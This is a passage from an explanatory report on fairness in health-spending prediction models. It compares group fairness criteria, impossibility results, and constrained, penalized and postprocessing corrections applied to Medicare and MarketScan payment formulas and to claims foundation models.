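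Most payment formulas use ordinary least squares, which picks the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. If the formula has a variable for diabetes, this makes the average error for people with diabetes zero in the data analysts used to fit it. The study *Incorporating self-reported health measures in risk equalization through constrained regression* shows this pattern for most of the illness groups in the Dutch formula. For groups without a variable, the average error can differ from zero. CMS acknowledges that its formula may predict too much or too little for some smaller groups defined by characteristics the formula doesn't include.

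ReClaim has no such guarantee for any group, even one whose diagnosis code is in its vocabulary. It is trained to predict the next token, which does not force a year of simulated bills to match a group's actual total, so someone has to measure the gap for each group after training.

### Why equal forecasts are usually the wrong goal

Zink and Rose define fairness in payment formulas by the forecast errors for each group. They reject requiring the same average forecast for every group, because many underpaid groups cost more to treat. In the example, equal averages would mean forecasting $6,000 for people with and without a mental health diagnosis. Plans would then lose $4,000 on each person with a diagnosis, twice as much as before, and gain $1,000 on each of the others.

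Zero average error can also be the wrong target. Reitsma and colleagues used claims from 4.4 million people in traditional Medicare to fit a formula close to Medicare's own. Net compensation was +$691 for Black beneficiaries, +$1,088 for Hispanic beneficiaries and −$129 for White beneficiaries. Requiring zero net compensation for every group would cut payments for Black and Hispanic beneficiaries. But their recorded spending may be low partly because they had more trouble getting care, and if so, the cut would make that problem worse.

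Reitsma and colleagues work with fair spending targets, levels of net compensation that policymakers choose in advance. One way to set a target is to estimate what a group's care would have cost if the group had the same access to care as White beneficiaries. To make this estimate, the team compared people of the same age, sex, county, disability history and number of diagnosed conditions. The comparison relies on recorded diagnoses, so the target would be too low for a group with many undiagnosed illnesses. The team presents its targets as illustrations and says that real ones should come from wide consultation and more research.

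A group's average error can also look acceptable when forecasts are too high for some members and too low for others. The Medicare formula that Bergquist and colleagues tested underpaid plans on average for people with mental illness, but a plan could still profit by attracting those with no other major condition.

### Criteria for yes-or-no flags

Suppose a model scores each member by the estimated probability that their care will cost more than $30,000 next year, and the insurer flags everyone whose score is above some cutoff. Each of the main fairness criteria requires a different quantity to be the same in every group.

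| Criterion | What must be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of people flagged |
| Equalized odds | The share flagged among people who turn out to be high cost (the true-positive rate, or recall), and the share flagged among people who do not (the false-positive rate) |
| Equal opportunity | The true-positive rate only |
| Calibration within groups | The share who turn out to be high cost among people with the same score, which should also match the score |
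| Equal precision | The share who turn out to be high cost among people flagged |

Demographic parity is the simplest criterion to check because it does not require outcome data. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, give two reasons why it is a poor criterion in general. First, an insurer could flag the sickest people in one group and random people in another, and still pass as long as it flagged the same percentage of each group. Second, if high costs are more common in one group, even a perfect forecast fails.

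Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity as alternatives, both of which a perfect forecast always meets. They also argued that equalized odds gives an organization a reason to collect better data on groups the model predicts poorly, because poor predictions for one group limit what the organization can do for every group.

When a model is calibrated within groups, a nurse or an actuary can read its scores the same way for everyone. If it gives 100 women and 100 men a score of 30%, about 30 of each should turn out to be high cost. A model that is well calibrated for the whole population may not be well calibrated within each group. *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* (2026) found that a standard recalibration step improved a model's overall calibration but widened the calibration gaps between groups, because it applied the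 same adjustment to everyone. The study did not test any of the claims foundation models described here.

Equal precision differs from calibration because it depends on the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 30%, and everyone above it scores 40% in one group and 80% in the other. If both sets of scores are perfectly calibrated, precision is 40% in the first group and 80% in the second. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) makes this point about scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and calls equal precision "predictive parity."

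Some developers leave race or sex out of the model, which is called fairness through unawareness. Hardt and colleagues explain that this doesn't work when other inputs reveal the same information. Leaving these variables out can also make predictions worse. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) compared two versions of a disease-risk model in a setting where family history was less completely reported for Black participants. The version without race underestimated their risk. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half with the highest predicted risk under that version, and 74.4% under the version that used race.

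### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

In 2016, the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, wrongly labeled Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. The developer replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true, and that the gap in wrong labels followed from the label's equal accuracy because Black defendants in the data had a higher recorded rate of reoffending (51%, compared with 39% for White defendants).

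The same arithmetic applies to a high-cost flag. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group who turn out to be high cost. Let r be recall and v be precision. In a group of N people, the flag correctly identifies N × p × r of them. With a precision of v, the number of false alarms must be N × p × r × (1 − v) / v. Dividing by the N × (1 − p) people who are not high cost gives the false-positive rate:

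FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × r

If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, the last two terms are the same for both groups and only the first differs. The groups' false-positive rates must therefore differ, unless precision is perfect or the flag finds no one.

Suppose the base rate is 10% among a plan's younger members and 20% among its older members, and the flag has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.6 in both groups.

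| | Younger members | Older members |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| High cost | 100 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Not high cost | 900 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 6.7% | 15% |

An older member who will not be high cost is more than twice as likely as a younger one to be wrongly flagged. One way the insurer could remove this difference is to keep precision equal and lower the older members' false-positive rate to 6.7%. Under the formula, however, their recall would then fall from 60% to about 27%, so the flag would find only 53 of the 200 high-cost older members instead of 120.

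The other option is to keep recall at 60% in both groups and let precision differ. With a false-positive rate of 6.7% in both groups, 69% of flagged older members and 50% of flagged younger members would be true cases. Chouldechova suggests that accepting unequal precision may be best in some cases, and that using different cutoffs for each group can help. But cutoffs alone might not produce these exact numbers, because a higher cutoff for older members reduces false alarms but also misses more true cases. Keeping recall at 60% would then require a more accurate model.

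The size of a violation depends on how an auditor reports it. *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turns both criteria into ratios, with 1 as the ideal. The ratio for demographic parity is the lowest share flagged divided by the highest, here 12% / 24% = 0.5. The ratio for equalized odds is the smaller of the ratio of true-positive rates (here 1.0) and the ratio of false-positive rates (here 0.44). These ratios can look alarming when the rates are low, since 1% against 2% also gives 0.5.

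*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a cutoff. The three conditions are calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups for people who turn out to be high cost, and equal average scores across groups for people who do not. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

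The argument is short. Let h be the average score among high-cost people and l the average among the rest, and suppose that both are the same in every group. Calibration requires the average score in each group to equal its base rate p:

p × h + (1 − p) × l = p

This rearranges to l = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − h). With base rates of 10% and 20%, l would have to equal both (1 − h) / 9 and (1 − h) / 4. The only solution is h = 1 and l = 0, so every high-cost person must score 100% and everyone else zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. The result holds for any method of producing scores, so making a foundation model larger doesn't avoid it.

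Unequal error rates do not necessarily mean that a model treats a group badly. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) imagine a forecast made a year ahead that gives one city an 80% chance of rain each day for ten days and another city a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecast was as good as could be expected, yet it gave the first city's dry days an 80% chance of rain and the second city's only 20%. Older members' higher false-positive rate may likewise result from a difference in base rates. That explanation is less reassuring when the base rates themselves reflect unequal access to care.

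### Calibration for smaller groups

Better estimates of each person's probability also tend to be better calibrated within groups, but calibration within groups is a weak requirement. Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups of 1,000 will have high costs. In the first group, the model gives 100 people a score of 60% and the other 900 a score of about 4%. Members of the second group have short insurance histories, and the model gives all of them 10%. Both sets of scores can be calibrated. A care program that enrolls the 100 people with the highest scores would include 60 of the 100 high-cost people in the first group and none in the second.

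*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes how groups that are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores. A program that selects people with the highest scores therefore tends to leave these groups out. For insurers, they could include people who have just enrolled or who rarely see a doctor.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose a stricter standard called multicalibration. An auditor specifies a large collection of subgroups, which may overlap, such as women with diabetes or rural men over 60. For every subgroup S and every score s, the average outcome among members of S with that score must be within a small margin α of s:

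|E[outcome given S and score s] − s| ≤ α

The software corrects scores one subgroup at a time. If people in one subgroup have scores of 20% but 30% of them turn out to be high cost, the software raises their scores by about ten percentage points. It repeats this until no subgroup has a gap larger than α. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this can be done without making a model's predictions less accurate overall.

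In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) tested multicalibration on conventional models that predict whether an emergency patient will need a hospital bed. They used 160,016 visits to one Boston hospital. Without correction, the average calibration error across combined groups of race or ethnicity and gender was 0.083. Correcting for race and gender separately lowered it to 0.074, and correcting for their combinations lowered it to 0.065. The models' AUC stayed at about 0.85.

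Multicalibration requires large subgroups and data that record the traits defining them, and claims data may lack either. MarketScan does not record race, so researchers cannot apply multicalibration to race there. Lett and colleagues divided each subgroup by score band and ignored any resulting group with less than 0.1% of the sample. American Indian and Alaska Native patients made only 427 visits, or 0.3% of the total, so splitting them by gender and score would have left most of the groups too small to correct.

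Audits of dollar forecasts need larger groups than audits of yes-or-no flags because a few huge bills can shift an average. Given the spread of spending in the Medicare sample, the average cost for a group of 100 people has a standard error of about $1,860. An auditor who found a $2,000 gap in a group that size could not easily tell it from chance. In a group of 10,000, the standard error would be about $186, and the same gap would be clear.

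### Fairness to individuals

Every criterion so far compares averages across groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, instead require a model to treat similar people similarly. In one simple form, if d(x, x′) measures how different two people are for the purpose of the decision, their forecasts f may differ by no more than a fixed multiple L of that distance:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

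Choosing d is difficult. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of an employer who must judge how similar applicants are when they have different mixes of degrees and work experience. An insurer would have to decide whether someone with diabetes and mild depression is closer to someone with diabetes alone or to someone with severe depression. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes that this task falls to the people who set policy. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) concludes that the lack of suitable measures has prevented practical use of the idea, and proposes learning a measure from the judgments of a knowledgeable person who is free of explicit bias.

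Analysts can easily compute the distance between two patients' embeddings from a foundation model, but that distance can reflect differences in care as well as health, because the embeddings come from records of care. Ana and Beth have the same kidney disease but different access to a specialist, and their claims are very different. Their embeddings would probably be far apart, so a rule based on that distance would permit very different forecasts for two equally sick people.

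Counterfactual fairness compares a person with themselves. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes it as treating someone the same as the person they would have been if a protected trait, such as race, were different. Let Ŷ(a) be the forecast for someone if their protected trait had been a, with all the consequences that follow from it. For a person with trait a and history x, the criterion requires

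P(Ŷ(a) = y given x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y given x, a)

for every possible forecast y and every other value a′ of the trait.

To test this, an auditor needs a causal model of how a trait such as sex affects where someone works, which insurance they have, when they see a doctor and what the doctor records. Claims data don't contain enough information to establish such a model, and two experts could reasonably draw it differently. Changing only the sex token in ReClaim's input isn't enough, because replacing "male" with "female" would leave the rest of a man's history in place, including any treatment for prostate cancer.

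### Most criteria trust the recorded outcome

Zink and Rose caution that their measures rely on the assumption that the spending data are unbiased. A model that forecast everyone's bills to the dollar would pass all four but still rank Beth below Ana for the care program.

Yes-or-no criteria have the same problem. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups of 1,000 have a disease, and doctors diagnose all 100 in the first group but only 60 in the second. A flag marks half of the diagnosed people and 10% of those without a diagnosis in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds when measured against diagnoses. But the 40 undiagnosed people in the second group are also sick. If the flag marks 10% of them, it finds 34 of the 100 sick people in that group, compared with 50 in the first.

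Chouldechova raises the same concern about crime, since courts record arrests and many offenders are never caught. Multicalibration doesn't solve the problem either, because Hébert-Johnson and colleagues designed it to prevent a model from adding new bias while it learns and did not address bias already in the data.

Demographic parity does not rely on the recorded outcome, but it ignores real differences in need. Individual and counterfactual fairness can also avoid relying on that outcome, but someone must choose a distance measure for the first and a causal model for the second. For the other criteria, the best remedy is to repeat the test with a second outcome that reflects need more closely, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with chronic conditions and laboratory results.

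### Matching criteria to uses

Which criterion to use depends mainly on which error does the most harm. Lett and colleagues focused on missed admissions because they judged that wrongly sending a patient home could be worse than an unnecessary admission. They lowered the highest miss rate of any group while trying to keep overall accuracy high. They chose this over just requiring equal miss rates because a developer can equalize the rates by making the model worse for the group it serves best.

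In a care management program, a person the model misses may go without a nurse's help, while a false alarm mostly just leads to an unneeded phone call. False alarms matter more when a flag leads to extra scrutiny or a denial. When an insurer uses a forecast to set a payment, there is no flag, and the average error in dollars matters most.

Demographic parity fits few of these uses. It makes most sense where need is known to be about the same in every group, for example when a plan sends reminders for a vaccine all adults should have. It can also give an early warning before outcomes are available, though a difference in flag rates does not prove unfairness.

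| Use | Criteria that fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to health plans | Net compensation near zero, or at a chosen target, plus predictive ratios | A predictable loss on a group gives plans a reason to avoid it. A nonzero target makes sense if past spending was too low. |
| Budgets, premiums and stop-loss insurance | Predictive ratios near 1 and calibration within groups | The insurer has to pay the actual bills, so the amounts and the probabilities of very large claims need to be right. |
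| Selecting people for care management | Equal opportunity, measured against illness or avoidable hospital stays, with a check on groups that are hard to predict | A miss can cost someone help, and past spending understates need for people with poor access to care. |
| Benefit design | Multicalibration across the groups that a rule would affect | A coverage rule may apply to a narrow group whose errors disappear in a broad average. The test does not show what the rule would change. |
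| Prior authorization | Equal rates of wrongly denied care, judged by independent clinical review, and similar treatment of similar cases | The harm falls on one patient, and past approvals are a poor standard if earlier reviewers made unfair decisions. |
| Research on treatments | Equalized odds when a model identifies outcomes, and calibration within groups when it estimates who would receive a treatment | If a model misses more outcomes in one group, a study can mistake the difference for an effect of the drug. |

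## Adjusting a spending forecast to meet a fairness target

When a payment formula underpays for a group, a regulator can choose a target for that group's net compensation and change the forecasts to reach it. Bergquist and colleagues did this by altering the spending data before they fitted the formula. Analysts can also change how they fit the formula, or fit it as usual and correct the forecasts afterward. Nearly all the evidence on spending comes from linear payment formulas, not foundation models.

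### Constraints, penalties and corrections

Ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a payment formula, can be written as:

minimize Σ (yᵢ − θ·xᵢ)²

Here xᵢ lists person i's age, sex and diagnoses, θ lists the dollars the formula pays for each, and θ·xᵢ is the forecast.

Constrained regression minimizes the same sum, but it considers only formulas that give group g a chosen net compensation t:

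minimize Σ (yᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² subject to NC(g) = t

With t = 0, the average forecast for the group must equal its average cost. A second constraint can hold total payments fixed.

The constraint can redistribute money only through the variables in the formula. In the previous section's example, 200 of the plan's 1,000 enrollees have a mental health diagnosis, and the plan is paid $2,000 too little for each of them. Suppose the formula has no variable for that diagnosis, but pays a base amount for everyone and an extra amount for chronic pain, which affects half of the people with a mental health diagnosis and a quarter of the others. To raise the average payment for the mental health group by $2,000 without changing total payments, the formula has to pay $10,000 more for each person with chronic pain and lower everyone's base amount by $3,000.

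The group's average is now right, but the payment for someone with a mental health diagnosis and no chronic pain has fallen by $3,000. The plan receives $7,000 more for someone with chronic pain and no mental health diagnosis. With the spread of spending in the Medicare sample described earlier, this correction would lower R-squared by about 6 percentage points. If chronic pain affected 80% of the group and 17.5% of the others, the same correction would lower it by only about 1 point. A constraint therefore reduces R-squared less when the formula's variables are more closely correlated with membership in the group.

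Penalized regression adds a charge for unfairness to the sum of squared errors and lets the software trade one against the other. Zink and Rose proposed a penalty on the group's average shortfall, which is net compensation with the sign reversed:

minimize Σ (yᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² − λ × NC(g)

An older version penalizes the square of the mean residual difference:

minimize Σ (yᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² + λ × MRD²

The number λ sets how much accuracy the analyst will give up for a smaller gap. The squared penalty is smallest when the gap is zero, so it never pushes the formula past that point. The first penalty keeps falling as payments for the group rise, even after the gap has closed, so a large λ can turn an underpayment into an overpayment.

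Postprocessing keeps the formula unchanged and adds a fixed amount to the forecast for each member of the group. In the example, the regulator would add $2,000 for each person with a mental health diagnosis and subtract $500 for everyone else. This meets the target exactly, and here it would also raise R-squared slightly because the correction matches real costs. But the payment then depends directly on group membership, so the payer has to know who belongs to the group, and plans gain a reason to record more mental health diagnoses.

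### Closing the gap for mental health and substance use disorders

Zink and Rose tested five constrained or penalized methods on their sample of 100,000 MarketScan enrollees, aged 21 to 63. They used age, sex and 62 diagnosis categories from 2015 to predict spending in 2016. They fitted each formula on four-fifths of the people and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until everyone had been in a test group. The table shows the fairest setting they found for each method.

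| Method | Net compensation, people with a disorder | Net compensation, everyone else | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | −$1,872 | $293 | 12.9% |
| Penalty on mean residual difference | −$1,208 | $188 | 12.8% |
| Constraint, partial correction | −$411 | $62 | 12.6% |
| Penalty on net compensation | −$232 | $34 | 12.5% |
| Constraint on covariance | −$46 | $4 | 12.4% |
| Constraint on average error | −$46 | $4 | 12.4% |

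The partial correction sets the group's average forecast to a weighted average of its actual cost (80%) and the ordinary forecast (20%). The covariance constraint limits how strongly the errors vary with group membership. The covariance constraint and the constraint on average error removed 98% of the underpayment and lowered R-squared by half a percentage point.

Closing most of the gap reduces accuracy less than readers might expect from these figures. In a linear formula, the added squared error grows with the square of the change the constraint makes to the group's average, so closing half the gap adds about a quarter as much error as closing all of it. The results roughly fit this rule. The partial correction closed 78% of the gap and lowered R-squared by 0.3 points, while the penalty on mean residual difference closed 35% and lowered R-squared by 0.1 points.

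The penalty on net compensation worked well at λ = 10,000. At 20,000 and 30,000, the formula paid far too much for people with a disorder, and at 30,000 R-squared dropped to 9%. Zink and Rose suggest starting with λ at a tenth of the number of people in the data.

The covariance constraint raised the payment for schizophrenia by 180%, the largest relative increase for any condition. As in the chronic pain example, the extra money went to conditions that had a variable in the formula. The formula's mental health categories cover only a small share of the people with a diagnosed disorder, so a plan may receive much more for a person with schizophrenia and little more for one with mild depression. The average underpayment for the group is almost gone, but a plan could still lose money on many people in it.

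In simulations where the formula had the wrong functional form or lacked important variables, the two most successful constraints often failed to improve fairness without losing more than a tenth of R-squared. The penalty on net compensation improved fairness within that limit. A hard constraint forces the formula to meet the target even if its variables are poorly suited to doing so, while a penalty allows it to fall short.

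### Raising Medicare payments for four groups at once

In August 2025, Reitsma and colleagues took on the harder problem of meeting nonzero targets for four racial and ethnic groups at the same time. Their main sample was 4,398,035 people aged 65 or older who had traditional Medicare but not Medicaid. The baseline formula used age, sex, 86 diagnosis categories, disability history and county to predict 2019 spending from 2018 records.

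They set the targets in two ways. For the first, they subtracted each group's actual spending from the equal-access estimate described earlier, which came from a regression fitted to White beneficiaries only. For the second, they added 5% of average spending, or $417, to the payment for each person in the four groups. The 5% figure comes from the bonus that Medicare pays to plans with high quality ratings.

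The table shows the first set of targets. The last column adds the change to the baseline, and the White row shows the effect of postprocessing.

| Group | Observed spending | Baseline net compensation | Change | New net compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | $9,043 | −$448 | +$300 | −$148 |
| Asian or Other Pacific Islander | $5,868 | $1,513 | +$604 | $2,117 |
| Black | $7,734 | $691 | +$518 | $1,209 |
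| Hispanic | $6,550 | $1,088 | +$513 | $1,601 |
| Non-Hispanic White | $8,557 | −$129 | −$68 | −$197 |

The baseline formula already pays $691 more per Black beneficiary than their care costs, but that gap reflects low spending at least as much as generous payment. The formula has no variable for race, so it pays for a diagnosis at roughly its average cost across all beneficiaries, 86% of whom are White. If Black beneficiaries with the same diagnoses get less care, the formula will pay more than their care costs. The team estimates that equal access would have raised spending on Black beneficiaries by about $1,209 per person. The baseline payment covers $691 of that, and the adjustment adds the remaining $518.

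Postprocessing funds the increases by reducing payments for White beneficiaries. Multiplying each group's increase by its size gives a total of about $259 million in this sample. Spread across 3,785,544 White beneficiaries, the reduction is $68 each, or 0.8% of an average payment of $8,428. With the 5% targets, it would be about $54 each. Reitsma and colleagues estimate that if the government funded the increases with new money instead, total spending on Medicare's private plans would rise by less than 2%.

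Accuracy fell very little. Constrained regression lowered R-squared from 12.7% to 12.6% with the first set of targets, and postprocessing left it at 12.7%. The mean absolute error rose by at most $21, from $8,359 to $8,380. Results were similar in data for 2017–2018 and 2019–2020.

The changes in the table would raise the average squared error by about 160,000, while the variance of spending is about 345 million, so R-squared should fall by only about 0.05 percentage points. Fairer payments would therefore barely reduce the formula's overall fit. But R-squared could not be used to detect a badly chosen target, because adding a few hundred dollars for the wrong group would barely change it either.

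### Who gains under each method

Postprocessing changes the payment by the same amount for every person in a group. A plan receives $518 more for every Black beneficiary, whether healthy and in a wealthy county or sick and in a poor one, and $68 less for every White beneficiary, however sick or poor.

Constrained regression changes the payments for health conditions. Payments rose for conditions that were more common in the four groups than in the sample as a whole, and fell for many others. The median change was −$14, and the middle half of the changes ran from −$68 to +$30. A plan can therefore receive more for a White person who has a condition whose payment rose, but may receive no more than before for a Black person who has none of those conditions. People whom Medicare lists as "other" race also tended to benefit, even though the team set no target for them.

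In every racial and ethnic group, constrained regression generally produced higher payments than postprocessing for people in the most disadvantaged counties, as ranked by an index of socioeconomic disadvantage. Because the formula includes a variable for each county, some of this difference may come from the amounts it assigns to counties rather than to conditions.

Constrained regression also depends less on each person's recorded race. Medicare's race data come partly from an algorithm that guesses race, and Reitsma and colleagues acknowledge that misclassification remains a problem. Under postprocessing, a plan receives the wrong payment for anyone whose race is recorded incorrectly. Constrained regression uses race only to calculate group averages while fitting the formula, although enough wrong entries would still distort those averages.

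The Netherlands has already used constrained regression to set payments for people with several chronic illnesses. Most of the objections to the Medicare proposal apply less strongly there because the group is defined by health.

### Objections to changing the payments

The most practical objection is that the money goes to health plans rather than patients. A plan that receives $518 more for each Black member could use the money to improve those members' access to specialists, cut premiums for everyone, or keep it. Competition might lead plans to attract these members with better benefits, but the formula doesn't require plans to offer them.

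Reitsma and colleagues accept this. They did not model how insurers would respond or whether patients would get more care, and they say that any reform needs a system to ensure that plans use the money well. Their policy brief on the study, *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (Reitsma, McGuire and Rose, 2025), repeats the need for such a system but does not design one. Their reply is reasonable but limited. Higher payments may be necessary for better care but not sufficient, and the study provides evidence only about the payments.

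Critics can also object that the targets are political choices. The two sets of targets support this objection. Under one, American Indian and Alaska Native beneficiaries would get $300 and Asian and Pacific Islander beneficiaries $604, while under the other both groups would get $417. The first method also treats spending on White beneficiaries as the right amount, though some of the care it paid for may be unnecessary.

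The estimate for Asian and Pacific Islander beneficiaries has another problem. Only 2.3% of them died in the payment year, compared with 4.0% of White beneficiaries. Part of the difference is probably because they were about a year younger on average and had fewer diagnosed conditions. But if they were also healthier in ways that a count of diagnoses misses, some of their low spending reflects good health, and a target based on equal access would be too high. Good health seems a weaker explanation for Black beneficiaries, whose death rate was 3.5% despite a similar age difference.

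The authors reply that their targets are only illustrations. An earlier brief on Zink and Rose's work, Stanford HAI's *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Health Plan Payments* (2022), also does not recommend one formula and calls for debate with patients' groups, researchers and insurers. Keeping the present formula is a political choice too, because it means continuing to pay plans $448 less than the cost of care for the average American Indian or Alaska Native beneficiary.

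Race-based payments also face legal limits. US courts apply their strictest review to government decisions that treat individuals differently by race, as postprocessing does. Constrained regression looks easier to defend because the payment is the same for any two people with the same age, sex, county and conditions. According to the policy brief, it changes payments for conditions "regardless of the race or ethnicity of the beneficiary." However, the regulator would still have used race to choose those payments, and a court might examine that purpose. Reitsma and colleagues do not discuss the legal question. A target based on income or a health condition would avoid much of the legal problem, though it might miss some of the differences that the racial targets are meant to correct.

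### A constraint on a foundation model's final layer

Constrained regression is the most direct method to apply to a foundation model. A developer would freeze the model, use it to turn each person's history into an embedding, and fit a linear formula that predicts next year's spending from the embedding. The objective stays the same, but the embedding replaces the list of diagnoses. The developer could then require zero net compensation for people with a mental health diagnosis, or set targets for several groups.

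Researchers have tried the parts of this method separately. In *FoMoH*, Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025) fitted linear models to frozen embeddings of health records, but without a fairness constraint. *Medical Concept Representation Learning from Claims Data* (2019) used embeddings learned from claims to predict costs for risk adjustment. That model overestimated risk for elderly people, especially women, and underestimated it for children up to age two. Constraints on those age and sex groups could have removed their average errors in the data used to fit the model.

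An embedding contains many more numbers than a payment formula has medical conditions, so it will often predict more accurately who belongs to a group. The chronic pain example suggests that the fairness constraint would then reduce accuracy less, but the correction would be harder to inspect. Zink and Rose could see that the payment for schizophrenia had risen by 180%, whereas a regulator couldn't interpret a change in the weight on the 300th number of an embedding. If the embedding reveals race through patterns of care, the constraint could work much like a direct payment by race without anyone noticing.

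### A penalty during fine-tuning

A developer can instead keep training the model, with a fairness penalty in the quantity it minimizes. Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, write out such a loss for a small neural network that predicts an amount:

minimize Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + Σ λ_g × [NC(reference group) − NC(g)]

The second sum runs over all the groups the developer wants to protect, each with its own λ. Like Zink and Rose's penalty, this sum keeps rewarding higher forecasts after the gap has closed, so the developer has to choose each λ carefully.

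Nakamoto and colleagues did not test this version, but they tested a related penalty on a conventional model that predicts kidney failure in 67,901 high-risk patients. Without a penalty, the model's recall was 6 percentage points lower for Black patients than for White patients, 8 points lower for Hispanic non-White patients and 15 points lower for Asian patients. The best-balanced version closed the first two gaps and left accuracy at 95%, but the gap for Asian patients was still 10 points. Other versions cut that gap to between 2 and 4 points but lowered overall recall by 6 to 11 points. Only about 100 of the 1,434 Asian patients developed kidney failure, so the model had few such cases to learn from.

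Spending would be harder to handle because a few huge bills can distort a group's average. Neural networks usually train on small batches of people. In a batch of 256, about 35 would have a mental health or substance use disorder if the group were as common as in Zink and Rose's sample. If their spending varied as much as it does in Medicare, the standard error of their average would be about $3,100, which is larger than the $1,872 gap the penalty is supposed to close. A developer would need much bigger batches or a running average over many batches.

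ReClaim forecasts spending by adding up randomly generated cost tokens, so ordinary training methods have no smooth quantity to adjust. The developer would also have to add an output that predicts the annual total directly, then apply the penalty to that output.

Hooman, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test on health records in *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME*. They combined BEHRT, a Transformer for coded records, with a language model for clinical notes, and trained them on data from 33,721 intensive care patients. The loss penalized differences in error rates by age, ethnicity and insurance. When predicting death in intensive care, the model had the smallest gaps between groups and an AUC of 94%, compared with 90% to 93% for four other approaches to reducing bias.

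Other results from the same study are less convincing. The model scored 100% at predicting long stays from the first day of data, which is implausible and suggests that information about the outcome leaked into the inputs. For mechanical ventilation, its differences in error rates were larger than those of two simpler methods, even though the penalty targeted these differences. A stronger penalty did not reliably make the model fairer, and the strongest setting gave the worst result on the measure that the penalty used.

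Imaging studies have also tried fairness-aware fine-tuning. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) penalizes the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups and trains only a small set of added weights. *FairLLaVA* (2026) reports smaller gaps and similar overall performance in a model that writes chest X-ray reports. Fine-tuning without a fairness goal narrows gaps less reliably. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026), adapters improved overall performance but did not consistently narrow the gaps.

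A gap between groups that disappears in the training data can reappear in new patients. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) found this problem in large image models, and also found that equalizing performance for one trait could widen the gap between age groups. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020), a penalty did little to equalize recall between men and women in one hospital readmission model. Developers therefore have to measure the gaps again on people whose data was not used in training, including in groups that the penalty did not cover.

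### A correction to simulated spending

Postprocessing is the easiest method to apply to ReClaim because it needs only the forecasts. An analyst would run the 20 simulations for each person in a separate set of patients, compare each group's average forecast with its average actual spending, and adjust that group's future forecasts by the difference. An insurer could do this even with a vendor's model whose weights it can't see.

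*General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested a more flexible correction on data about income, credit and reoffending. It trained a second model to adjust the first one's predictions. This achieved nearly the same balance of fairness and accuracy as building fairness into the first model's training. It is unknown whether this holds for medical spending. There seems to be no published test of a constraint, a penalty or a correction on spending forecasts from a claims foundation model.

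How the insurer corrects the forecast matters if it also uses the simulations to flag high-cost members. Suppose the model forecasts an average of $8,000 for a group that actually averages $10,000. Adding $2,000 to every simulated year corrects the average, but it also adds $2,000 in bills to years with no simulated care. Multiplying every year by 1.25 corrects the average and leaves years with no spending at zero, but it moves years between $24,000 and $30,000 up to or over the $30,000 high-cost threshold. Either change can alter who gets flagged, so the insurer should correct payments and flags separately, checking payments against actual spending and flags against which members actually had high costs.

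An analyst also needs to know who belongs to each group. MarketScan has the diagnoses needed to estimate a correction for mental health, but it lacks race data. To reproduce the Medicare targets, a developer would have to run the model on Medicare claims or another source that records race.

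## How well foundation models perform across patient groups

Pretraining might narrow performance gaps between patient groups even without a fairness constraint. When a developer trains a conventional model on a few thousand labeled patients, a small group may contribute only a few cases. A foundation model has already processed millions of patient histories, so it may need fewer examples from each group to recognize a condition such as worsening kidney disease. But those histories also reflect differences in access to care, and pretraining gives the model more opportunity to learn those differences. Most published tests compare how well models predict deaths or new diagnoses in each group, not how well they predict spending.

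### The Columbia benchmark

Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed comparison in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*. They tested six foundation models on the records of about 6.7 million patients at Columbia University's medical center in New York, and ran fewer tests on records from a Boston hospital. They pretrained every model from scratch on each hospital's data. Each model had about 120 million weights, slightly fewer than the smallest ReClaim model.

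The team then froze the models and fitted a logistic regression to their embeddings for each of 14 tasks. Three tasks concerned hospital stays (death, readmission within 30 days, and a stay of more than a week), and the other 11 concerned diseases from high blood pressure to pancreatic cancer. For comparison, the team trained four conventional models on each task, mostly using counts of past events, and reported the best one.

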